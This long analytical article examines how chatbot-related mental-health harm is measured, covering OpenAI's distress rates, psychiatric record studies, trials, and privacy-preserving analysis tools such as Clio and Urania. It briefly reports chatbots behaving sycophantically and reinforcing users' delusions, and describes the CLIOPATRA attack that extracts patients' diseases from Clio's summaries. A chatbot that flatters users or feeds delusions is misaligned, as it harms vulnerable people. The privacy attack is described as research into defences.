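Suppose the same one million people use a chatbot every week, and 1,500 of them discuss a suicide plan in any given week. If it is the same 1,500 people every week, the yearly rate is 0.15%. If it is a different 1,500 each week, the yearly total is 78,000 people, or 7.8%. The weekly rate is the same in both cases, but a small group in lasting danger needs different kinds of help from a much larger group going through brief crises.

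To find out which is closer to the truth, a company would have to link each user's labels from week to week. It would also have to decide how to count occasional users, since someone who opens ChatGPT twice a year appears in a yearly total but in at most two weekly totals.

OpenAI's rates are therefore difficult to compare with surveys. Platformer reported them alongside an estimate from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US charity, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That estimate covers a year, one country and one age group, and people can have serious thoughts of suicide without making a plan or telling a chatbot. It gives a sense of how common such distress is, but the gap between 12.6% and OpenAI's 0.15% doesn't show that ChatGPT users are safer than other people or that the classifier missed anyone.

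### What a 65% reduction leaves out

OpenAI's other main claim was that replies in real use fell short of its guidelines 65% to 80% less often than before. It did not publish the starting rate. A 65% reduction would leave 7,000 failures per 100,000 replies in these conversations if there had been 20,000 before the update, but 700 if there had been 2,000. The figures also don't separate serious failures from minor ones. They cover all replies that did "not fully comply" with the desired behaviour, which would include a reply that encouraged a delusion and might include one that was safe but clumsy.

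Errors by the grader can also distort the percentage. Suppose poor replies really fell from 10% to 2%, a reduction of 80%. A grader that catches 90% of poor replies but also marks 2% of good ones as poor would report a fall from 10.8% to about 3.8%, or 65%, which understates the improvement. The grader could also overstate the improvement if the model had learned superficial habits that the grader marks as good. This is a risk here because OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance.

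The clinicians' ratings provide a partial check. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and judged that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones than GPT-4o. These reductions are smaller than the 65% to 80% in real use, but the clinicians were judging hard cases and comparing the update with a different baseline model. OpenAI again did not report the starting rates.

The clinicians gave the same verdict on a reply between 71% and 77% of the time, which OpenAI described as "fair" agreement. Some agreement would occur by chance, since two people who each rejected 30% of replies at random would agree on 58% of them. The clinicians were judging the quality of replies, so these figures do not show how often experts would agree that a user was at risk.

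### Why hard tests do not give real failure rates

The automated tests had starting scores, but OpenAI warned in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that the error rates did not represent average use. The company had built the tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, because a test that every model passes can't show progress.

Some news coverage missed the warning. Mediafax's *Tendință îngrijorătoare*, a Romanian report citing Sky News, took the 91% score for suicide and self-harm to mean that ChatGPT fails to direct vulnerable people to help in 9% of cases, and suggested that tens of thousands of people could be affected. The failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower, since most conversations are easier than the test's, which were chosen to cause failures. The rate could also be higher, because real users may cause failures that the test's designers did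 not think of.

Choosing cases this way also affects the comparison between models. The August version of GPT-5 was likely to score badly on conversations chosen because existing models had trouble with them, and a different model might have done somewhat better even without special training. This effect probably doesn't explain all of the rise from 27% to 92% on the psychosis and mania test, because the rise is so large. But the 27% score doesn't mean that ChatGPT had previously mishandled 73% of real conversations about delusions.

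The measured improvement between the same two models depends on the test. OpenAI's announcement reported a rise from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm. The addendum, published the same day, reported smaller gains on two self-harm tests, from 87% to 93% for conversations about a user's intent and from 81% to 89% for requests for instructions.

### Whether newer figures exist

When OpenAI published its rates, Platformer hoped for updated ones within six months to a year. OpenAI does not appear to have released any by early October 2026. Its February update reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new rate of distress. In August, Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% from the previous October. Applied to 900 million users, that rate gave more than 1.35 million people a week. This was 150,000 more than Platformer's total,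 entirely because the number of users had grown. The calculation assumes that the rate stayed the same through ten months of changes to the model and its audience.

OpenAI has instead published more test results. It added tests on mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release checks and reported updated scores with GPT-5.1. In May 2026, it announced a 50% gain in safe responses in tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but didn't give the starting rate. Since a score can't exceed 100%, the earlier system must have responded safely in at most two-thirds of those tests. For long conversations about harm to others, OpenAI reported a 16% gain.

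More recently, OpenAI said that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported these figures in October 2026, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*. They are more informative than a relative gain because they include a starting point, but they still come from simulations.

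In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced a public test developed with more than 80 mental health experts. The announcement also put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the test has 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 28.3% are emergencies and 53.5% are not acute. OpenAI warned that the mix of topics does not reflect how often they come up in ChatGPT, so other organisations can use the test to compare models but not to estimate how many people are in danger.

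OpenAI's first report on teenagers, also released in October, describes real use. The Indian Express article *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Without the same figure for similar conversations with no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway. The newspaper reported no rate of suicidal intent, psychosis or dependence among teenagers.

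In August 2026, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published a much larger independent test, with over 50,000 simulated conversations and 77 AI model versions. In the test, newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes struggled with creative writing and role play about suicide. This is useful evidence about how models reply, but like OpenAI's tests, it does not measure how often such conversations take place.

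The closest thing to a newer rate from another company comes from the disempowerment study of Claude, which sampled conversations from December 2025. It found severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations, or 0.33%. This figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15%, because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations while OpenAI counted users, and the study's definition of vulnerability was broader than suicidal intent.

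A second set of figures from OpenAI might not be comparable with the first. The company has warned that its measuring tools change over time, so a fall from 0.15% to 0.10% could come from a narrower definition or a stricter classifier. To deal with this problem, Pinterest records each version of its policies and prompts and periodically relabels older samples under the new rules. OpenAI could do the same if it still had the conversations from 2025, or it could run both the old and new classifiers on current conversations and publish both rates.

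## Linking conversations to injury in the world

Even if OpenAI's 0.15% were exactly right, it would count only people who wrote something. Suppose a man tells a chatbot on Tuesday night that he plans to take an overdose, the chatbot gives him the number of a crisis line, and he stops writing. The stored conversation would be the same whether he called the number, fell asleep, opened another app or took the overdose. The company can infer that he survived if he uses the chatbot again on Friday, but it can infer very little if he doesn't come back, because people stop using apps for many reasons.

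Knowing that a user was harmed would not show whether the chatbot caused the harm. If a user becomes psychotic after weeks of long conversations, the chatbot may have fed the delusion, or the illness may have come first and driven the conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, lists compulsive use and disrupted sleep among the less obvious harms of chatbots and says they may precede a more serious crisis. But sleeping little is also a symptom of mania, so a log full of messages sent at 4 a.m. doesn't reveal which came first, the heavy chatbot use or the illness.

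Factors other than the chatbot may also have contributed to an injury. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a single patient. The clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and did not consider it the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that published cases of "AI-associated psychosis" show symptoms starting or worsening during a period of chatbot use, which cannot establish that the chatbot was responsible.

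A high rate of distress may also reflect who seeks help. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people, depending on the sample, use chatbots for their mental health. If a chatbot became better at responding to despair, its measured rate might rise because more people in despair turned to it. The rate might also fall because the chatbot had become cold and useless and those people had left. Comparing two companies' rates has the same problem, since one may have more users who are already unwell.

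### Incident reports

An incident report is an account of a suspected harm sent in by a user, relative, clinician, company or journalist. It usually starts from the outcome, which the logs lack.

Two public collections of incident reports cover all kinds of AI. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from anyone, mostly links to news stories. Its editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event into one numbered incident. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses software to scan the world's news for articles about AI-related harm and group them by event. The OECD separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have.

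Both collections therefore depend heavily on what journalists cover. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide sued OpenAI in 2025, and the case became widely known. Someone who lost a job and a marriage during a delusion but told no reporter would probably appear in neither. Laws requiring companies to report incidents could add some of the missing cases.

The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, collects accounts and chat logs from the people affected. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that the project had almost 450 stories of delusional spirals from 31 countries. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, says that only about 5% of these conversations began with someone seeking therapy. If that is typical, monitoring only conversations that open with a mental health problem would miss the early stages of most such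 cases. But the 5% may be too low, because people choose whether to submit their stories, and families of those already in treatment may blame the illness and never contact the project.

### Borrowing from drug safety

Drug regulators have worked with this kind of evidence for decades. They receive reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, often without knowing how many people took the drug. One of their methods is to compare reports on different drugs and look more closely when a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one of them.

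The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Applied to chatbots, it could work as follows, with invented numbers:

| | Reports of worsened delusions | Reports of anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | a = 40 | b = 360 | 400 |
| All other chatbots | c = 60 | d = 2,340 | 2,400 |

proportional reporting ratio = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Worsened delusions make up 10% of the reports on the first chatbot and 2.5% of the reports on the others, a ratio of 4. Under a common screening rule, which Evans, Waller and Davis proposed for drugs in 2001, a combination of product and harm deserves review if it has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts depart from what we would expect if the two shares were equal. If they were equal, a value of 4 or more would occur about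 one time in twenty. Here the value is about 56, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Reviewers would then read the 40 reports and look for other explanations.

Publicity is one of the things that can distort the ratio. Suppose a lawsuit over the first chatbot prompts 40 more people to report delusions they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The ratio rises from 4 to 7.3, although the chatbot has not become more dangerous. Publicity can also hide a problem. Suppose instead that the company leaks its customers' data and 500 people complain. Delusions then make up only 40 of 900 reports, and the ratio falls to about 1.8, below the screening threshold, although the number of people with delusions has not changed.

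The ratio also doesn't measure risk per user. Suppose the first chatbot, which has the alarming ratio, has 800 million users and the others have 100 million between them. The first then has one report of delusions per 20 million users, while the others have twelve. ChatGPT accounts for most of the Human Line Project's cases, but it also has very many users, so the count alone doesn't show that it is riskier than its competitors.

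Calculating the rate per user requires comparable user counts, which are hard to find. Mills Rodrigo gives a weekly count for ChatGPT, more than 750 million "active" users for Google's Gemini, and outside estimates of 18 to 30 million for Claude. Hours of use would be a better denominator, since someone who talks to a chatbot all night has more exposure than someone who asks it to convert ounces to grams. Reports would also have to name the model because, unlike a drug, whose formula stays the same, "ChatGPT" has covered many different models.

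The method also needs a database that collects many kinds of complaint. The Human Line Project gathers stories of delusion, so in its data delusions would make up nearly all the reports on every chatbot, and each ratio would be close to 1. A general complaints service could provide more variety. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments might set up an ombudsman to take citizens' reports of harm from AI.

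### What psychiatric records show

Clinical records have an advantage over press reports because a professional has examined the patient. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, warned that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. His group then searched the records of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services, which serve about 1.4 million residents. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes the search.

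The records covered nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025 and contained more than ten million notes. The researchers searched for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", plus twenty misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested, such as "ChatGBT". The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

The researchers judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. Delusions worsened in 11 cases, the largest group. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved patients with eating disorders who used chatbots to fixate on counting calories. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and another 20 who used them for practical tasks.

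The Danish rate (38 out of 54,000, or 0.07%) matches OpenAI's weekly rate for signs of psychosis or mania only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness in one week, while the Danish group counted patients whose existing illness seemed to worsen over almost three years.

The 0.07% figure also does not measure how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search could find only patients who mentioned them and whose clinicians wrote it down. It would also have missed many users of other brands. These gaps make the count too low, perhaps far too low. But some of the 38 patients might have deteriorated anyway, and the group that judged the cases was testing its own leader's hypothesis. The six cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm also include patients who asked a chatbot about methods, which does not show that the chatbot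 made them worse.

Aarhus University's press release on the study, *New research*, reports that notes describing potentially harmful use clearly increased over time. Østergaard attributes part of the increase to growing awareness among staff. He thinks the evidence is strong enough to advise caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, though the researchers stress that they have not shown cause and effect. That advice seems reasonable, since a doctor can recommend caution before anyone has measured the risk.

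A larger American study appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October 2026. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center's notes from December 2022 to April 2026. Of 215,712 patients, 73 had both a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI. The researchers sorted these 73 into three groups:

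| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| AI featured in a delusion, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

Most of the 28 patients in the first group were having their first episode of psychosis, and Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in this early phase may be especially vulnerable. This is a useful lead, but clinicians may also question new patients more thoroughly than those they have known for years, and so record more about chatbots. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had brought on psychosis in a previously healthy person in only three.

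Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers connect this to the model's known sycophancy but say their design cannot establish causation. Slightly more than half of the study period fell after the release, and chatbot use and press coverage of "AI psychosis" both grew during those months. So an increase was likely even if GPT-4o was no worse than the models before it.

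The 28 patients are 0.013% of the total, which Bergson and colleagues say "converges" with OpenAI's rates for psychosis or mania. The comparison is weak because their figure covers more than three years and counts only patients whose notes linked a chatbot to worsening psychosis, while OpenAI's rates include any possible sign of psychosis or mania, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it.

Both studies also lack the most useful comparison, which would show whether patients who used chatbots fared worse than similar patients who didn't. The Vanderbilt researchers compared three groups whose notes all mentioned AI, and the Danish researchers examined only patients whose notes mentioned chatbots.

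### Experiments

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that problematic chatbot use correlates with mental health symptoms. To find out whether the use leads to the symptoms or the symptoms lead to the use, researchers can randomly assign people to different kinds of use. The groups should then be alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference too large to be chance probably comes from the assignment.

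The best-known trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the companion to OpenAI and MIT's study of ChatGPT logs. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

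The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Fang and colleagues had reported some differences between conditions in the March 2025 version of the paper, which this result supersedes. Heavier users fared worse regardless of their assigned condition, which is the finding Peart and colleagues cite. But this is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use.

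Every group used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without one. It was also far too small to study injury. At OpenAI's published rate, one or two of the 981 participants would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. To detect a doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a trial would normally need about 23,500 people in each of two groups.

Later in 2025, a smaller trial included a group without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of around 0.4 standard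 deviations or more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano think this may be cause for concern, but the scale measured only the size of the effect, so someone who felt much closer to their family scored the same as someone who felt much more distant. The researchers also could not assign people to see the chatbot as humanlike, so this finding, like the result on heavier use in the trial by Fang and colleagues, cannot establish cause.

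The largest of these experiments came from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In one trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 adults had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

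The warmer versions increased participants' sadness at the end of a conversation by about six points on a 100-point scale, compared with the colder ones. Participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Participants were most attached to moderately warm versions. After four weeks, the researchers found no discernible benefit to participants' psychosocial health.

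Unlike the earlier finding about heavier users, this is good evidence that a chatbot's design can cause attachment, which is close to the "emotional reliance" that OpenAI counts. A company could therefore reduce that signal by changing the model's manner. It is unclear whether this would prevent any injury, because sadness at the end of a chat is a mild outcome and four weeks is a short time. The group with a single conversation was also not a group without AI. A third of the participants in the four-week trial said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and the others probably had similar access to it.

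### What a linked study would need

Suppose a company flagged 10,000 users for suicidal planning, and hospital records showed that 200 of them, or 2%, needed emergency treatment for self-harm within a month. That rate would be far higher than in the general population, but these users were already in danger before they used the chatbot. Judging the chatbot's effect would therefore require knowing the rate among equally distressed people who never used one. If that rate were 3%, the chatbot might be protecting its users, and if it were only 1%, the chatbot might be harming them.

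Even reaching the 2% would be difficult. Someone would have to match accounts to patients, and many accounts include little more than an email address. The company would need to keep the dates of the conversations, the model version and some record of the replies for long enough to connect them with a later hospital visit or death. An independent body could do the matching using only labels and dates, which would keep medical records from the company and chats from the hospital. If the study depended on users' consent, it would leave out users who had died and might leave out those in crisis, who are the cases that matter most.

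Finding a fair comparison group is even harder. People who confide in a chatbot may be lonelier than other people with the same diagnosis, or less willing to see a doctor. Researchers can match patients on age, diagnosis and earlier suicide attempts, but not on traits that nobody recorded.

Hospitals could start by asking every psychiatric patient about chatbots, as Bergson and colleagues recommend. This would identify non-users as well as users, and show how common chatbot use is among patients. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that such estimates are largely absent. Finding that 40% of people admitted with psychosis had used a chatbot would be unremarkable if 40% of similar patients who stayed well had used one too.

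Companies could create a better comparison themselves. If a company randomly assigned users to the old or new version of its chatbot in A/B tests, and an independent body counted later emergency visits in both groups, any clear difference would probably be due to the new version. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% in the share of flagged users with an emergency visit would take about 10,800 people in each group. OpenAI's rates imply that more than a million ChatGPT users meet its definition every week, so there would be enough people even if only a small fraction agreed to take part. Such an experiment would show whether one version leads to fewer injuries than another. To learn whether people in distress are better off with no chatbot, researchers would still need a group without one, as in the Replika trial.

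## Analysing conversations in aggregate without reading them

A classifier counts only the harms that someone has already defined. If a chatbot began persuading people to stop taking their medication and nobody had thought to look for that, the published rates would stay the same. Staff might find the problem by reading large numbers of private conversations, but few users would want that. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative built at Anthropic, in which a language model reads the conversations and people see only descriptions of groups of similar ones. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, but most of the literature still calls it Clio.

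### From a conversation to a cluster

Suppose a man tells Claude that he has bipolar disorder and has hardly slept for three nights, and asks for help explaining his absence to the bakery where he works.

Clio first extracts "facets", or attributes, from each conversation. Ordinary software computes the simple ones, such as the number of turns. Claude extracts the others by answering questions about the conversation. For example, when asked what the user is requesting, it might write, "The user wants help explaining an absence to an employer."

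An embedding model then turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means sorts the answers into k groups, or clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The analysts choose k, which can be in the many thousands.

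Next, Claude reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a short description and a title, such as "Write messages to employers about absence". It also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad subjects and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

What analysts can find depends on the question used in the first step. If it is about the user's task, this conversation will be grouped with ordinary sick notes, and analysts will miss that three nights without sleep could be a sign of mania. If it is about the user's emotional state, the conversation might be grouped with others from people in distress.

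Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

- The prompt for summarising each conversation tells Claude to leave out private details.
- Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
- The prompt for describing each cluster again tells Claude to leave out private details.
- A model audits the finished descriptions, and Clio removes any that contain private information.

Anthropic defines private information broadly enough to cover small groups, such as a 15-person business, so the bakery should not appear in any description. But only one of the four layers, the minimum cluster size, is a fixed rule. The other three depend on a model following its prompt, and Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object in *Urania*, a Google paper on a rival system, that this might not work with future models.

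### Anthropic's tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio placed 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. The researchers had given Clio the list of subjects, so the test shows that it can sort conversations, but not that it would discover subjects that weren't on the list. When they ran it without the list, most of the clusters looked sensible to them, although many questions about geopolitics were grouped with technical support.

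Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about worrying subjects, such as dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures. The test itself may explain part of the drop, because some categories overlapped and Claude tended to be evasive when writing harmful conversations. But these subjects matter most in monitoring for harm.

Both sets were artificial, so reviewers also read 200 real conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most mistakes came in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the user's requests but usually kept the more harmful ones.

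For the privacy test, a model graded material from 5,000 real conversations at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, as did about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The grader had correctly judged 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, about half of them containing invented private details. But the tests did not include deliberate attempts to make the system leak private information.

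Tamkin and colleagues estimated that this kind of analysis costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, of which $45 pays for a small model to summarise the conversations. At that price, a company could analyse a million conversations for less than $500, so cost is a poor reason not to do it.

### What clusters can and cannot show

Clio can find patterns that no single conversation reveals. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and the company banned them. Staff also ran Clio after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer, and separately before the 2024 US elections. Both times, they expected misuse but could not predict what form it would take.

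Aggregate analysis can also check classifiers. Claude scored how concerning each conversation in a large sample was, and the researchers looked for clusters where its scores disagreed with Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had also missed many requests to translate sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role play on sensitive themes. A company could look for gaps in a suicide classifier this way, but it would not find cases that both Claude and the classifier missed.

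In this work, Anthropic was mainly looking for people who misuse Claude. Harm to the users themselves may be harder to recognise from a cluster's title. One cluster was called "Interpret and analyze dreams, consciousness, and altered states". Some of those users may have been losing touch with reality and others reading philosophy, but an analyst who sees only the title and description can't tell them apart.

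Anthropic learned more about these limits in 2026, when it let three outside research groups put their own questions to Clio. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted them.

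Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that clusters tend to exaggerate harm. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault, however small, in every one. The prompt for naming clusters also slightly favours names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so a reply that agrees with the user may be placed in a cluster called "uncritical sycophancy". Cluster sizes are also unreliable, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and a conversation about several subjects is counted in only one cluster.

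Anthropic therefore advises researchers to measure prevalence with classifiers and to use clusters to learn what kinds of conversation make up each category. It adds that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to conversation topics. Nobody had tested how well Clio judges a user's emotional state or the chatbot's behaviour, the judgments that monitoring for harm would need most.

### Leaks from published descriptions

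A description of a group can still expose one of its members. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured the simplest kind of leak, in which a description repeats something a user wrote. The adversary in this test reads only what the company publishes. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted unique strings, or "canaries", such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of them. When the descriptions quoted sample conversations, they leaked at least one canary from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

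Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and used software to remove text that looked like contact details. No canaries leaked, but this is less reassuring because the software's search patterns included the canaries' format. The software would have missed a phrase like "the only midwife in the village". Mehta also tested the two defences only together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Clio should leak less than a system that quotes its users, because Clio prompts Claude to leave out private details.

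A more determined adversary might add their own conversations to the data. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) studied this threat on a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They mixed medical conversations from 100 invented patients with 1,000 real chats from the public WildChat collection, and tested one patient at a time. The adversary knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the patient's disease from Clio's descriptions. A language model given only those three facts guessed the disease correctly for 22% of patients.

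The researchers ran Clio with four families of language model. In one version of the attack, the adversary named a disease only when a description seemed to reveal it:

| Models running Clio | Patients for whom the adversary named a disease | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 65%" therefore comes from Qwen, while Anthropic uses Claude. The attack also became less effective with more data. Against Claude models, an adversary who knew five symptoms could name the disease for 26% of patients when Clio analysed 1,000 chats, but only 2% when it analysed 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues consider even 2% a serious breach, because the adversary could be certain about those patients.

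Clio's automated audit flagged none of the 163 descriptions the researchers gave it, although the adversary had correctly extracted a disease from every one. It gave more than half of them the best possible privacy rating, often on the grounds that details such as age and gender were too general to identify anyone. That is reasonable for each detail on its own, but someone who already knows the patient can combine the details to work out who it is.

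These success rates assume that the patient's conversation is in the data. If a study samples one conversation in a hundred, 99 out of 100 potential victims will not be in it. Anthropic considered this type of attack in an appendix and judged it possible but extremely difficult, because it samples at random from a very large number of conversations and announces a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn about a study's design in advance.

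Anthropic also commissioned an outside test before releasing the data from its 2026 pilot. It gave specialists at Imperial College London the cluster descriptions and two weeks to identify any user, and they could not. They came closest by linking one cluster to a popular open-source software project. This is good evidence that the release was safe from someone who only reads it, but the Imperial team did not test what an adversary could do by adding conversations.

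### Adding noise to counts

Minimum group sizes have another weakness, unrelated to language models. Suppose a company reports that 1,000 users discussed suicide last month, then corrects the figure to 999 after one person deletes their account. Both groups are large, but anyone who knows who left can tell that they discussed suicide.

Differential privacy limits what such comparisons can reveal. It makes the published result partly random, so that any outcome is almost as likely without a particular person's record as with it. Formally, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets x and x′ that differ by one added or removed record, and for every set of outcomes E:

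Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If δ is zero, one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11% at ε = 0.1, and can multiply it by at most about 2.7 at ε = 1. A δ above zero allows a small extra chance of a larger difference. The guarantee holds whatever else the adversary knows, so nobody has to guess which details could identify someone.

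To protect a count of users, a company can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density at z is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|). This is enough noise to hide the addition or removal of one user, which changes the count by at most 1. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt). At ε = 1, the chance that it exceeds 3 is e^(−3), so the published count is within 3 of the true count about 95% of the time.

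| True number of users | Published number, 95% of the time | Largest error in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 to 13 | 30% |
| 100 | 97 to 103 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 9,997 to 10,003 | 0.03% |

For a figure covering a whole platform, such as OpenAI's 0.15%, the noise would be tiny compared with the classifier's own errors, so OpenAI could offer this protection with almost no loss of accuracy.

The ε values of separate releases about the same people add up, so publishing more means either weaker privacy or less accurate counts. To keep the total at 1 over 52 weekly reports, a company could use an ε of 1/52 each week. Each count would then be within about 156 of the truth 95% of the time. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of a million users, but it makes a count of 100 useless.

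Free text is harder to protect than a count. One unusual conversation could change any word of a cluster's description, and there is no obvious way to add noise to a sentence. Tamkin and colleagues said they used several informal layers of protection, without a mathematical guarantee, because Clio's descriptions are rich.

### Google's Urania

Urania avoids this problem by turning text into counts. It groups conversations with a differentially private version of k-means, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold. It then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts. Another model then writes a description from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any of the conversations.

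This last step cannot weaken the guarantee, because anything computed only from a differentially private result is just as private. Even if the model ignored its instructions, it could not reveal details it had not received. Urania's total ε is the sum of the amounts used for clustering, cluster sizes and keywords.

The descriptions lose a lot of detail in return. The keywords "medication", "stop" and "side effects" could come from people asking sensible questions or from people a chatbot had persuaded to stop their treatment. A new slang term for self-harm would not appear unless it was on the list. The noise can also push an empty cluster past the size threshold, and Urania then describes this nonexistent topic with random keywords.

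The loss of accuracy depends on the measure. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators in Urania's original tests preferred some of its summaries to ones written without formal privacy. Annamalai and colleagues emphasise that the same tests showed a substantial loss on several measures, including the range of topics covered, even when the privacy protection was weak. Both can be true because a summary can read well while other topics go missing, and the missing topics are the greater concern for harm monitoring.

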